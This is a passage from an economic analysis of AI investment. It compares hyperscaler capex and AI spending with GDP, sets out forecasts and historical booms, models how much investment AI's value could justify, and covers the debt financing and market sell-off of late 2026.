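| Juniewicz | All computing infrastructure in the US | US GDP | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% |
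| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide ($1 trillion) | World GDP | 2026 (forecast) | 0.9% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment in the US ($581 billion) | US GDP | 2026 (forecast) | 1.8% |
| The Overshoot | Five hyperscalers' capex worldwide | US GDP | First quarter of 2026 | About 2% |
| Wachter and Wachter | Five hyperscalers' capex worldwide ($755 billion) | US GDP | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| Wachter and Wachter | Five hyperscalers' capex worldwide ($1,090 billion) | US GDP | 2027 (estimate) | 3.4% |
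| Carpinelli and colleagues | All US investment in information-processing equipment and software | US GDP | First nine months of 2025 | About 4% |
| Gartner, in Business Standard | AI infrastructure worldwide ($1.56 trillion) | US GDP | 2026 (forecast) | 4.8% |

The last row divides Gartner's dollar total by US GDP to show how misleading a mismatched ratio can be. The same spending is about 1.4% of world GDP.

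The five-firm figures have a milder version of this problem, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, because American companies build data centres all over the world. Microsoft, for example, promised only that "more than half" of its $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would go to the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that the usual hyperscaler forecast, $794 billion for 2026, overstates AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion. The forecast also understates the world total by about $200 billion, because it leaves out private and foreign companies.

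Hyperscalers also spend money on things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs subtracts what they spent in 2022, because its analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. The same subtraction lowers Wachter and Wachter's total from $755 billion to $600 billion. Epoch AI, which published Juniewicz's estimate, uses official American statistics instead. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP and attributes everything above the trend to AI.

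Nobody knows what companies would have bought without the AI boom, so both methods could be wrong by a lot. If companies have been cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, Epoch AI's figure is too low. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that such baselines become less reliable over time.

Epoch AI's 0.8% and Goldman Sachs' 1.8% both describe AI investment inside the United States, but Goldman's figure is more than twice as large. Timing explains part of the gap. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders invested about $130 billion in the first quarter and will average about $180 billion a quarter over the year. If the spending Epoch AI counts rose in the same proportion, its 0.8% would become 1.1%. Scope probably explains most of the rest, since Epoch AI counts only three categories of spending.

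Goldman Sachs checked its total in two other ways, one based on the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out and one based on official investment and trade data. Both gave about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. All three methods measure AI spending largely as growth since 2022, so they could share an error, but 1.8% still seems the best figure for comparing AI with other American investment.

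Leases cause smaller discrepancies. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion, including equipment on finance leases (long leases that work much like purchases), while Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, relaying a Financial Times report, gives $75.8 billion. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and to rent them once they open. The other $33 billion will never appear in Meta's capex. Soto and colleagues expect headline capex to understate AI investment by more as such arrangements spread.

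Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid several of these problems by measuring how much computing the United States uses, whoever built it. They start with the electricity that AI data centres consume, work out how many hours of chip use it could power, and multiply by the rent for each type of chip. The result for 2025 is $219 billion, up 142% in a year and equal to about 0.7% of GDP. That is well below what companies spent on construction, partly because rent spreads the cost of a chip over its life. The method holds each chip's rent constant, so it misses any rise in rents caused by scarcity.

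### Spending on imported chips

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from spending. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on a data centre, of which $20 billion buys servers assembled in Mexico and $10 billion pays American builders. Investment rises by $30 billion and imports rise by $20 billion, so GDP rises by only $10 billion.

The United States designs most of the world's AI chips but imports much of the finished equipment. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending would have added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised American growth, but imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61 points, leaving about 0.14. In the following quarter, AI's net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth, after imports had subtracted 0.45. These are Soto and colleagues' estimates, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*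 (2026). The difference between the quarters may be due to companies importing servers in bursts.

According to The Overshoot, rising capex at the five hyperscalers appeared to contribute about one percentage point of the 6% growth in America's nominal GDP over the year to early 2026. This overstates AI's net effect because it counts imported servers and foreign data centres as American output.

Official figures can also miss American production. When an American company designs a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, the value of the design belongs in US GDP, but Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the accounts may not fully record it as an export. Correcting for this makes a large difference to growth estimates. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.2 percentage points to US growth in 2027 without semiconductor investment and 0.6 points with it, according to CNA's *AI to stay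 dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending stayed at 3% of GDP for a decade, the sums would be enormous, but spending would grow no faster than the rest of the economy and would contribute little to the growth rate. Any lasting effect on growth would have to come from what people do with the computers.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

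The companies have not published formal budgets for 2027, but Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Alphabet had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September. Outside forecasts differ mainly in which companies they cover.

| Forecast | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June 2026 | Five American hyperscalers | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
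| Moody's | The same five and CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce | The same five and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

Three of these forecasts appear in news reports: Moody's in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, TrendForce's in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and Goldman Sachs' in Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*. None of the first three totals includes SpaceX. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, about as much as Wachter and Wachter expect Amazon to spend.

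Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this boom. Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025*, written after the release of ChatGPT, predicted that $100 billion of that total would be in the United States. The bank later counted spending above the 2022 level, and by that method the five hyperscalers alone reached $226 billion in 2025. According to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint, by August 2026 analysts had raised their forecasts of spending in the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Their forecast for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

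This record is a reason to expect 2027 spending at the higher end of the forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about later years, because people who are slow to notice a boom may also be slow to notice when it ends. In a small reversal, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October. The company blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from suppliers rather than a change of plan.

Most published forecasts show growth in AI investment slowing sharply in 2028. In August, Goldman Sachs expected US AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. If GDP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, spending would rise by 46% in 2027 and 18% in 2028. The bank has since become more optimistic about 2027 and now expects AI spending to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of that year, or nearly 4% of US GDP, though this total includes intellectual property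 as well as hardware.

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, reports a consensus that hyperscaler capex will stay at about 3% of US GDP from 2027 to 2029. For that to happen, spending that has grown by more than half every year since 2023 would have to slow almost at once to the pace of the economy. Analysts may have no particular reason to expect this slowdown, and may simply be unwilling to project such fast growth further. Oracle, though, told investors that its capex would peak in the fiscal years ending in May 2027 and May 2028 and fall the following year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a Taiwanese news report.

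Amodei of Anthropic, whom Wachter and Wachter quote, expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". The low end of that range no longer looks extreme, because world AI investment would reach $2 trillion in 2028 if it grew by 11% from Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027. Reaching $3 trillion in 2029 would require growth of about 29% in both 2028 and 2029. If GDP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, $3 trillion would be about 8% of American GDP in 2029, or a little over 2% of the world's.

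### Railways, telecoms, housing and the Moon

Past booms show what share of their output economies have been able to put into one kind of project. The comparisons are only as reliable as their definitions, and the older ones use historians' estimates of GDP because official American figures begin in 1929.

| Boom or project | What the share counts | Peak | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
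| British railways | Railway construction | 1847 | About 7% |
| US railways | Railway investment | 19th century | Between 2% and 5% |
| US telecoms | Telecoms investment | 2000 | 1.2% to 1.5% |
| US housing | Home building | 2005 | 6.6% |
| Manhattan Project | Federal spending on the atomic bomb | 1944–45 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Federal spending on the Moon programme | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Second World War | US defence spending | 1944 | About 40% |
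| AI | US AI investment | 2026, still rising | 1.8% |

The British figure comes from the economic historian B. R. Mitchell, who published estimates of railway building in 1964 and compared them with national income. The range for American railways is the least precise entry. It comes from Goldman Sachs, which gives a single range of 2% to 5% for railways, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com era, according to eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*.

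Estimates of the same boom can differ. Slok puts peak telecoms spending at 1.2% of GDP, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about 1.5%, possibly because one counts only equipment and the other also counts cables and buildings. Goldman Sachs' range for the dot-com era starts at 2%, so it must include much more than telecoms.

Goldman Sachs puts AI spending within the United States at 1.8% of GDP in 2026. That is 1.2 to 1.5 times the telecoms peak and less than a third the size of the housing boom. Slok says AI spending is more than twice the telecoms peak, but he divides worldwide spending by American GDP.

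How much spending strains an economy depends more on its rise than on its level, because the extra workers and materials have to come from somewhere else. Slok's case is stronger when judged by the rise. American home building is always a few per cent of GDP, and during the boom it rose by 2.2 percentage points over about a decade. Telecoms spending rose by 0.4 points. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 2.5% of GDP for 2027 excludes the amount hyperscalers were spending in 2022, so it is roughly the rise since then. By that forecast, AI spending will have risen more than home building did, in about half the time.

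Slok warns that a boom this fast could reverse just as fast. Home building shrank from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% less than three years later, which made the recession severe. A similar fall in AI investment would probably do less direct damage to American output, because foreign factories that make servers and chips would bear much of the loss, whereas home building relied mostly on American labour.

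The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive year, according to a 2009 report by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be about $130 billion, slightly less than Meta alone expects to spend in 2026. People who want governments to take AI more seriously often call for a new Manhattan Project, but one of that size would add to AI spending without transforming it, because private companies have already passed the scale of both programmes.

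The Second World War shows what a state can redirect in an emergency. The American government paid for the war with heavy taxes and borrowing, and it stopped the production of civilian cars. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might do something similar, but the war is a poor guide to what investors would pay for voluntarily.

### Servers last for years, railways for decades

The track Britain laid in a year of railway building could be used for generations. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years.

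Suppose a company invests $100 billion in these proportions, its buildings last 20 years on average, and each asset loses the same amount of value every year. After five years, its servers are worth $11 billion and its buildings $26 billion, a total of $37 billion. A railway that cost the same and lasted 40 years would still be worth $87.5 billion.

Hardware could lose its value faster than this, because better chips make old ones uneconomic to run before they break. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that hardware stays useful for only three years, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

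Because servers have short lives, a given share of GDP spent on them adds less to computing power over time than it would if they lasted longer. Railway companies could stop building after 1847 and keep the network, but if hyperscalers stopped buying servers, they would lose most of their computing power within about six years. A growing part of each year's spending will therefore go on replacement. A company with $600 billion of servers that each last six years must spend about $100 billion a year, at constant prices, to keep the same number. The replacements have better chips, so its computing power still grows, but by less than the size of the budget suggests.

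### The United States, China and Europe

Goldman Sachs' figures imply that AI investment outside the United States will be about $420 billion in 2026, roughly 0.5% of the rest of the world's GDP. The equivalent share for the United States is more than three times as high. Some of the foreign total comes from American hyperscalers building abroad.

The United States has an even bigger lead in AI computing than in data centres generally. It has about half the world's data-centre capacity, according to estimates that Carpinelli and colleagues cite, and much of the rest is in China. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing in 2025 was equivalent to 10.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share of the world's supply implies a world total of 11 million to 17 million at the end of that year. The American share could therefore be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%,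 though the two estimates use different methods.

China's spending is harder to estimate. TrendForce's total of $957 billion for 2026 covers ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as well as the five American hyperscalers. If its American figure is close to the $794 billion consensus, the four Chinese companies are spending about $160 billion, a fifth as much. That would be about 0.8% of China's GDP, which is roughly $20 trillion. But if TrendForce's American figure is slightly above the consensus, the Chinese figure would be much lower, so $160 billion may well be too high.

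Europe has no company that spends on this scale. The European Commission's InvestAI plan, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The full amount would be roughly what Amazon expects to spend in 2026 alone. European businesses can still use plenty of computing, because American companies run data centres in Europe and sell access to data centres elsewhere. European governments have legal authority over the data centres on their territory, but they depend on American companies to build more.

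## How much spending the value of AI could justify

Companies will not go on buying AI hardware for decades unless it pays for itself, so the income that compute earns puts a ceiling on lasting investment. Each dollar of hardware has to earn enough in a year to cover the value it loses (the depreciation rate, δ) and the return its owner requires (r). If the whole stock of hardware is worth K, it must earn (δ + r)K. Let θ be the share of GDP, Y, that goes to the owners of compute after they have paid for electricity and staff. Then

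θY = (δ + r)K

To keep the stock growing as fast as the economy, at rate g, the owners must replace what wears out and add gK on top. They therefore invest (δ + g)K a year, which gives

investment as a share of GDP = θ × (δ + g) / (δ + r)

With depreciation of 25%, growth of 5% and a required return of 10%, the fraction is 30/35, or 0.86. Compute could then support investment of 8.6% of GDP if it earned 10% of GDP, or about 26% if it earned 30%.

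The fraction doesn't vary much. It is 0.75 if investors require a 15% return, and 0.81 if hardware loses only 17% of its value a year, so the spending that AI's value could justify depends almost entirely on θ.

Spending can exceed the ceiling for a few years if investors expect income to grow quickly. For example, if the stock has to grow by 50% a year to meet demand, the same formula gives investment of 2.1 times what compute earns. Investing that much makes sense only if the owners expect growth to slow later and leave them with a surplus.

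### What compute could earn

At recent rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108 billion a year, and China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth as much. The total is roughly $120 billion, or 0.1% of world output. Even if all of it went to the owners of compute, it would sustain investment of only about $100 billion a year, while the world is investing about $1 trillion. This comparison somewhat understates the value of AI because it leaves out Google's AI revenue and whatever Meta gains from better advertising. Still, compute would have to earn about $1.2 trillion a year to sustain the present level of investment. If the revenue of those eight companies doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over three years.

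The upper end of the range is the money that employers now pay people. Potlogea and Ho put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year, which is 45% of world output and would support investment of 39%. (Besiroglu's figure for labour's share of income would make the wage bill more than $70 trillion.)

Owners of compute are unlikely to collect the full wage for work that AI takes over. If several companies offer contract review by AI, competition will push the price well below a lawyer's fee, and clients will keep most of the difference. Suppose AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy. At today's wages, θ would be about 33%. If the elasticity between cognitive and other work were 0.3, their preferred figure, cognitive work's share of spending would drop to about 9% if its price fell by 90%, and to 2% if its price fell by 99%. With an elasticity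 this low, cheaper AI supports less investment in chips.

AI developers, chip designers and power companies would also split what customers paid. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on the share of AI's value that developers capture, partly because AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes conditions under which θ would approach 100%. He assumes that AI could do every kind of work if given enough compute, and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and he calls this bottleneck work. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding anything back. He proves that compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still help with it. In the simplest case, output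 becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything people can do, and A converts compute into output. Labour's share of income is then H/(Q + H). Since Q keeps growing and H does not, labour's share falls towards zero. Wages stay above zero, because a worker still saves the compute that would otherwise do the job, and in the model they are on average higher than before. But they stop rising with output.

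This limit could be a long way off. If replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations a second, replacing the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 250 times the computing power of all the AI chips installed at the end of 2025. Compute would have to grow that much before it earned half of all income, even if the software already existed. At the top of Restrepo's range, 10^18 operations, the required growth would be another 1,000 times larger. His model has no separate land or buildings, so the 100% limit is too high for chips alone. He also takes the growth of compute as given, so his result shows who receives the income but not how much anyone would choose to invest.

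### How GATE works

Epoch AI built its GATE model partly to study that investment decision. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a loop that repeats every year:

1. Spending on chips adds to the stock of computing power, of which 30% wears out each year. Spending on research makes chips cheaper and software more efficient. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only new purchases.
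2. Part of the computing power trains models. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training enables AI to do the same additional share of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them. Within limits, 100 times as much computing per task does the work of 10 times as much training.
3. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers". The hardest tasks need about 30 H100 chips per worker at first, and fewer as software improves. Output depends on the work of people and machines together, with an elasticity of 0.6 between tasks, and on ordinary capital.
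4. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner knows how the economy will respond and aims to give the average household the best consumption over its whole future, counting later years for less. Higher output then pays for more investment in the next round.

The paper puts no fixed limit on spending, unlike Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress, which capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of GDP. Under the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five American hyperscalers actually invested $381 billion that year.

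Potlogea and Ho say the figure is so large because the wage bill is so large. If full automation would produce an extra $50 trillion a year, getting it six months sooner is worth $25 trillion, before discounting for the wait. The planner therefore spends heavily years before AI produces much.

Much of this money would pay for expanding quickly. GATE includes a penalty for expanding faster than chip factories can manage. By default, a planner who adds as much computing power in one year as already exists pays ten times the normal price. At higher rates, doubling the amount added can multiply the total cost by as much as 16. The $25 trillion is about 65 times the hyperscalers' $381 billion, but because of this penalty it would buy far less than 65 times as many chips.

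Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when it can do 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then made the assumptions less favourable. They first had the planner greatly underestimate how productive research is, to represent companies that cannot collect all the benefits of their discoveries. This hardly changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that AI would never get beyond 30% of tasks lowered that investment to about 15% of world output. With workers also prevented from moving to new tasks, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

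### Why actual spending is so far below GATE's

The default settings also produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the post that announced the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the team called it unrealistic for AI to take 20% of world output immediately. The reason it gave was that the model lets software replace people at every task, including physical ones, without robots. The model also omits technical progress outside AI, which would make growth even faster.

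Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits, may not know how much it will cost to automate physical tasks, or may be following one another. They also accept that the model could be wrong in ways investors can see. Even so, they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

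The figure of 15% of world output is weak evidence of how much companies would invest, because the planner counts the gains to every household, while a company counts only its own profit. Epoch AI's variation that accounts for uncollected benefits doesn't test this properly, since it lowers the apparent return on research but not the return on chips. A company that expected to keep a tenth of the value its chips created would invest far less than the 15% figure implies.

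In an outside review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publishing the paper. His only real disagreement was with the idea that AI labour accumulates. He thought that ideas, software and specialised hardware accumulate, while users start or stop digital workers as needed. He saw the fixed elasticity between tasks as a significant limitation for later work to address. He thought the forecasts could be fragile if AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced professionals later supervises or replaces them. He also found the trade-off between training and running models poorly explained, since the largest models usually cost the most to run, whereas GATE assumes that more training makes hard tasks cheaper.

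Golub questioned whether companies do too little AI research. They ignore the benefits to others, but also the risks of political instability or of losing control of weapons. They may also spend too much to get ahead in a market where the winner takes most of the profit. He wanted Epoch AI to add taxes and subsidies to the model to study these effects.

### Inferring the value of AI from what companies spend

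Wachter and Wachter instead take companies' spending as given and calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify it. They start from the condition behind the ceiling, which is that hardware must earn enough to cover its depreciation plus the required return.

The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will invest about $2,450 billion between 2024 and 2027. That is enough to replace what wears out, make the stock 2.7 times as large and keep it there. In the model, the most profitable stock of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the AI industry's productivity must also have risen 2.7-fold.

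Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column below applies the ceiling formula to their scenarios, using their depreciation rate of 25% and required return of 15%, with no growth between jumps and a third of the AI industry's output going to capital.

| Scenario | Chance | AI's share of output | GDP added by 2030 | Later AI investment per year | Share of GDP |
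|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion | 1.7% |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion | 4% |
| Singularity: two more | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion | 8% |

In the moderate scenario, AI is far more valuable than Acemoglu estimated, but yearly investment still falls to less than half of the $1,090 billion expected for 2027. Keeping investment at the 2027 level would require roughly one more jump in productivity.

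All this assumes that the companies invest rationally, so it would be circular to cite the 2.7-fold gain as evidence that the spending is justified. The gain is what managers must believe in if they expect to break even, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong, as telecoms companies were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest because each expects to win a market that only some of them can win. To test for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as though it would be the only survivor. The required gain still ranged from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. But a company can be as wrong about winning as about the technology, so the test does little to rule out a bubble.

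Companies could also invest less than AI's productivity justifies, because their managers are cautious or because they limit capacity to keep prices high.

Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the AI industry's long-run growth rate after 2030. American shares paid dividends of about 1% of their price in May 2026. If investors require an 8% annual return, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and Wachter and Wachter apply that rate to the AI industry. It is probably too high, because companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

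### Investment in a model with climate change

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate associated with Nordhaus. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, a planner chooses how much to invest, as in GATE, but the effect of AI on growth is calibrated to history. In one version, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

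| AI resembles | Best AI investment in 2100, weak climate policy | With warming held to 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier information technology | 3.3% of world output | 3.7% |
| An industrial revolution | 5.1% | 12.7% |

Climate policy raises AI investment because it limits warming, which damages the economy in which AI would earn its return. The effect is much larger in the second version, where faster growth causes more emissions.

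The best share of output to invest in AI falls at first and rises later. AI's help with research is worth most early on, before ideas get harder to find, while the gains from automation build up over decades. For 2025, Ye and colleagues report $40 billion of spending on cutting emissions in the industrial-revolution version of their model, or a fifth of a cent for each dollar invested in AI. These figures imply AI investment of about $20 trillion, although rounding allows anything from $14 trillion to $30 trillion. Their model therefore supports enormous early investment, as GATE does. A planner who is sure that AI will transform the economy, and who counts everyone's gains, has good reason to spend early.

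### The share each view of growth implies

If Acemoglu is right that AI will save 0.66% of GDP, customers will pay at most that much for it. This would limit justifiable spending to 0.6% of American GDP, or about $180 billion a year, which is less than a third of what Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026. Sales to foreign customers would raise the limit somewhat. Other versions of the ordinary-technology view allow for more spending. The owners of computers receive 3.0% of American business income, down from 4.3% around 2000. If AI earned a similar share, it could support investment of about 2.6% to 3.7% of GDP. The first version of DICE-AI is near the top of that range, as expected, because it is based on the same history.

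On the bottleneck view, AI investment as a share of GDP could rise and then fall. AI that did all cognitive work at today's wages could support investment of 29% of GDP, but competition would probably cut prices long before AI took over that much work. A 90% fall in price would reduce the maximum to 8% of GDP, and a 99% fall would reduce it to 2%.

The explosive-growth view implies a share of around 30% of GDP. The formula's 10% required return is too low for an economy that grows by 30% a year, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless the return is very high. On GATE's default settings, each percentage point of growth in consumption per person adds 1.45 points to a basic required return of 5%, which brings it to about 49%. If compute earned 45% of GDP, the present wage bill's share, lasting investment would be 34% of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu's separate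 calculation gives a similar figure of 28% of output, because growth of 30% requires a saving rate of 40%, and 70% of that saving goes into AI workers.

| View | Share of GDP that compute earns | Lasting investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology, Acemoglu's savings | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary technology, AI earns as much as computers | 3% to 4.3% | 2.6% to 3.7% |
| Bottleneck, price of cognitive work down 90% to 99% | 9% falling to 2% | 8% falling to 2% |
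| Explosive growth | 45% | 34% |

AI investment is about 0.9% of world output, which is still too low to distinguish between most of these views. Investment above 4% for a decade would be hard to reconcile with the ordinary-technology view, unless investors kept losing money. Income from compute would be better evidence than investment, because a boom can continue for years on mistaken hopes. If compute earned more than 4.3% of world output, or about $4.7 trillion a year, AI would already be worth more to its owners than computers were at their peak.

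## What finance and construction allow

Companies can invest as much as AI's value would justify only if investors provide the money and suppliers can deliver the chips, buildings and electricity. Until 2026, the money was easier to get. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still couldn't meet demand after spending tens of billions of dollars in recent quarters, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (2025). A year later the shortages remained, and investors were much less willing to pay for the build-out.

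### Cash flow and debt

Most hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the money a company's business brings in before it invests any, so they had little need to borrow. Epoch AI (2026) found that capital expenditure at the five largest had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while operating cash flow had grown only 23% a year. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

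The five companies invested $230 billion in that quarter, against cash flow of $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which uses figures from Binance Research. A year earlier, their cash flow had exceeded their investment by $61 billion. On Epoch AI's trends, investment would overtake cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but it had already done so at both. Only Microsoft still covered its investment from cash flow. All five were still profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis, because accounts spread the cost of a server over the years it is used.

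If both trends continued, the annualized shortfall would reach about $585 billion by the third quarter of 2027 and $1.45 trillion by the third quarter of 2028. American companies with good credit ratings sold a total of $1.88 trillion of bonds between January and early November 2026, already an annual record, and the five hyperscalers accounted for $371 billion of that, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026). By 2028 the hyperscalers would need an amount equal to more than three quarters of that total. Spending can hardly keep growing at 70% a year for that long unless AI starts to bring in cash much faster.

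Bonds are only part of the borrowing. A smaller company can borrow to build a data centre against a hyperscaler's promise to rent it for many years. The US Federal Reserve found that debt, guarantees and leases that have not yet started could together exceed $3 trillion (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The leases and guarantees are generally undiscounted, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The total therefore exaggerates the immediate burden, because it counts a dollar of rent due in 2040 the same as a dollar of debt due now.

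Lenders have become choosier. In February, investors offered nearly five dollars for every dollar of bonds the hyperscalers sold, but by July they offered less than two (Channel NewsAsia, *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools*, 2026). In the autumn, Oracle agreed to pay 8.65% on notes due in 2046, Meta 7.35% on notes due the same year, and Microsoft 6.15% on its new debt (Moltzen, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, 2026).

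Higher interest rates affect buildings more than chips. Hardware that loses 25% of its value a year must earn 31% of its price each year at a 6% interest rate and 34% at 9%, an increase of about a tenth. A building that loses 5% a year must earn 11% at a 6% rate and 14% at 9%, an increase of more than a quarter. Higher rates should therefore delay new data centres and power plants before they reduce chip purchases for existing sites.

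Companies can also sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion this way and SpaceX $75 billion, mainly for AI, according to a commentary by the fund manager AllianceBernstein in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Share sales add no interest payments, but they raise much less when share prices are low.

### The sell-off of late 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, after Democrats won control of Congress and investors began to expect tighter rules on data centres. By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of its largest companies outside finance, was briefly 20% below its October record, and the main index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak, according to Channel NewsAsia's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Anthropic's shares, first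 sold a week earlier, were 11% below their offer price.

Chip shares fell sharply again on 4 December. The trigger was a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its own target for the quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*

A fall in a company's share price doesn't reduce its cash if it isn't selling shares. Amazon kept its 2026 spending plan in late October and Alphabet said it would spend more in 2027, though both did so before the worst of the falls. Companies that specialize in renting out AI computing are less protected from the falls. CoreWeave's bonds were yielding almost 18% by 25 November. If it had to borrow at that rate, its chips would need to earn 43% of their price every year, compared with 31% for Microsoft's. It could not then match Microsoft's prices for long, so a shortage of finance would probably leave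 more of the industry's computing with the richest companies.

Lenders had shown little of this caution in 2025. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, charged AI businesses a margin of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices at the time implied that AI companies would make exceptional profits. The paper concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits. By November 2026 both groups had become more pessimistic.

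Much of the debt depends on a few AI developers paying their bills. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion run to 2045, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is delivered. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic has limited room to cut back. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was payable whether or not Anthropic used the computing.

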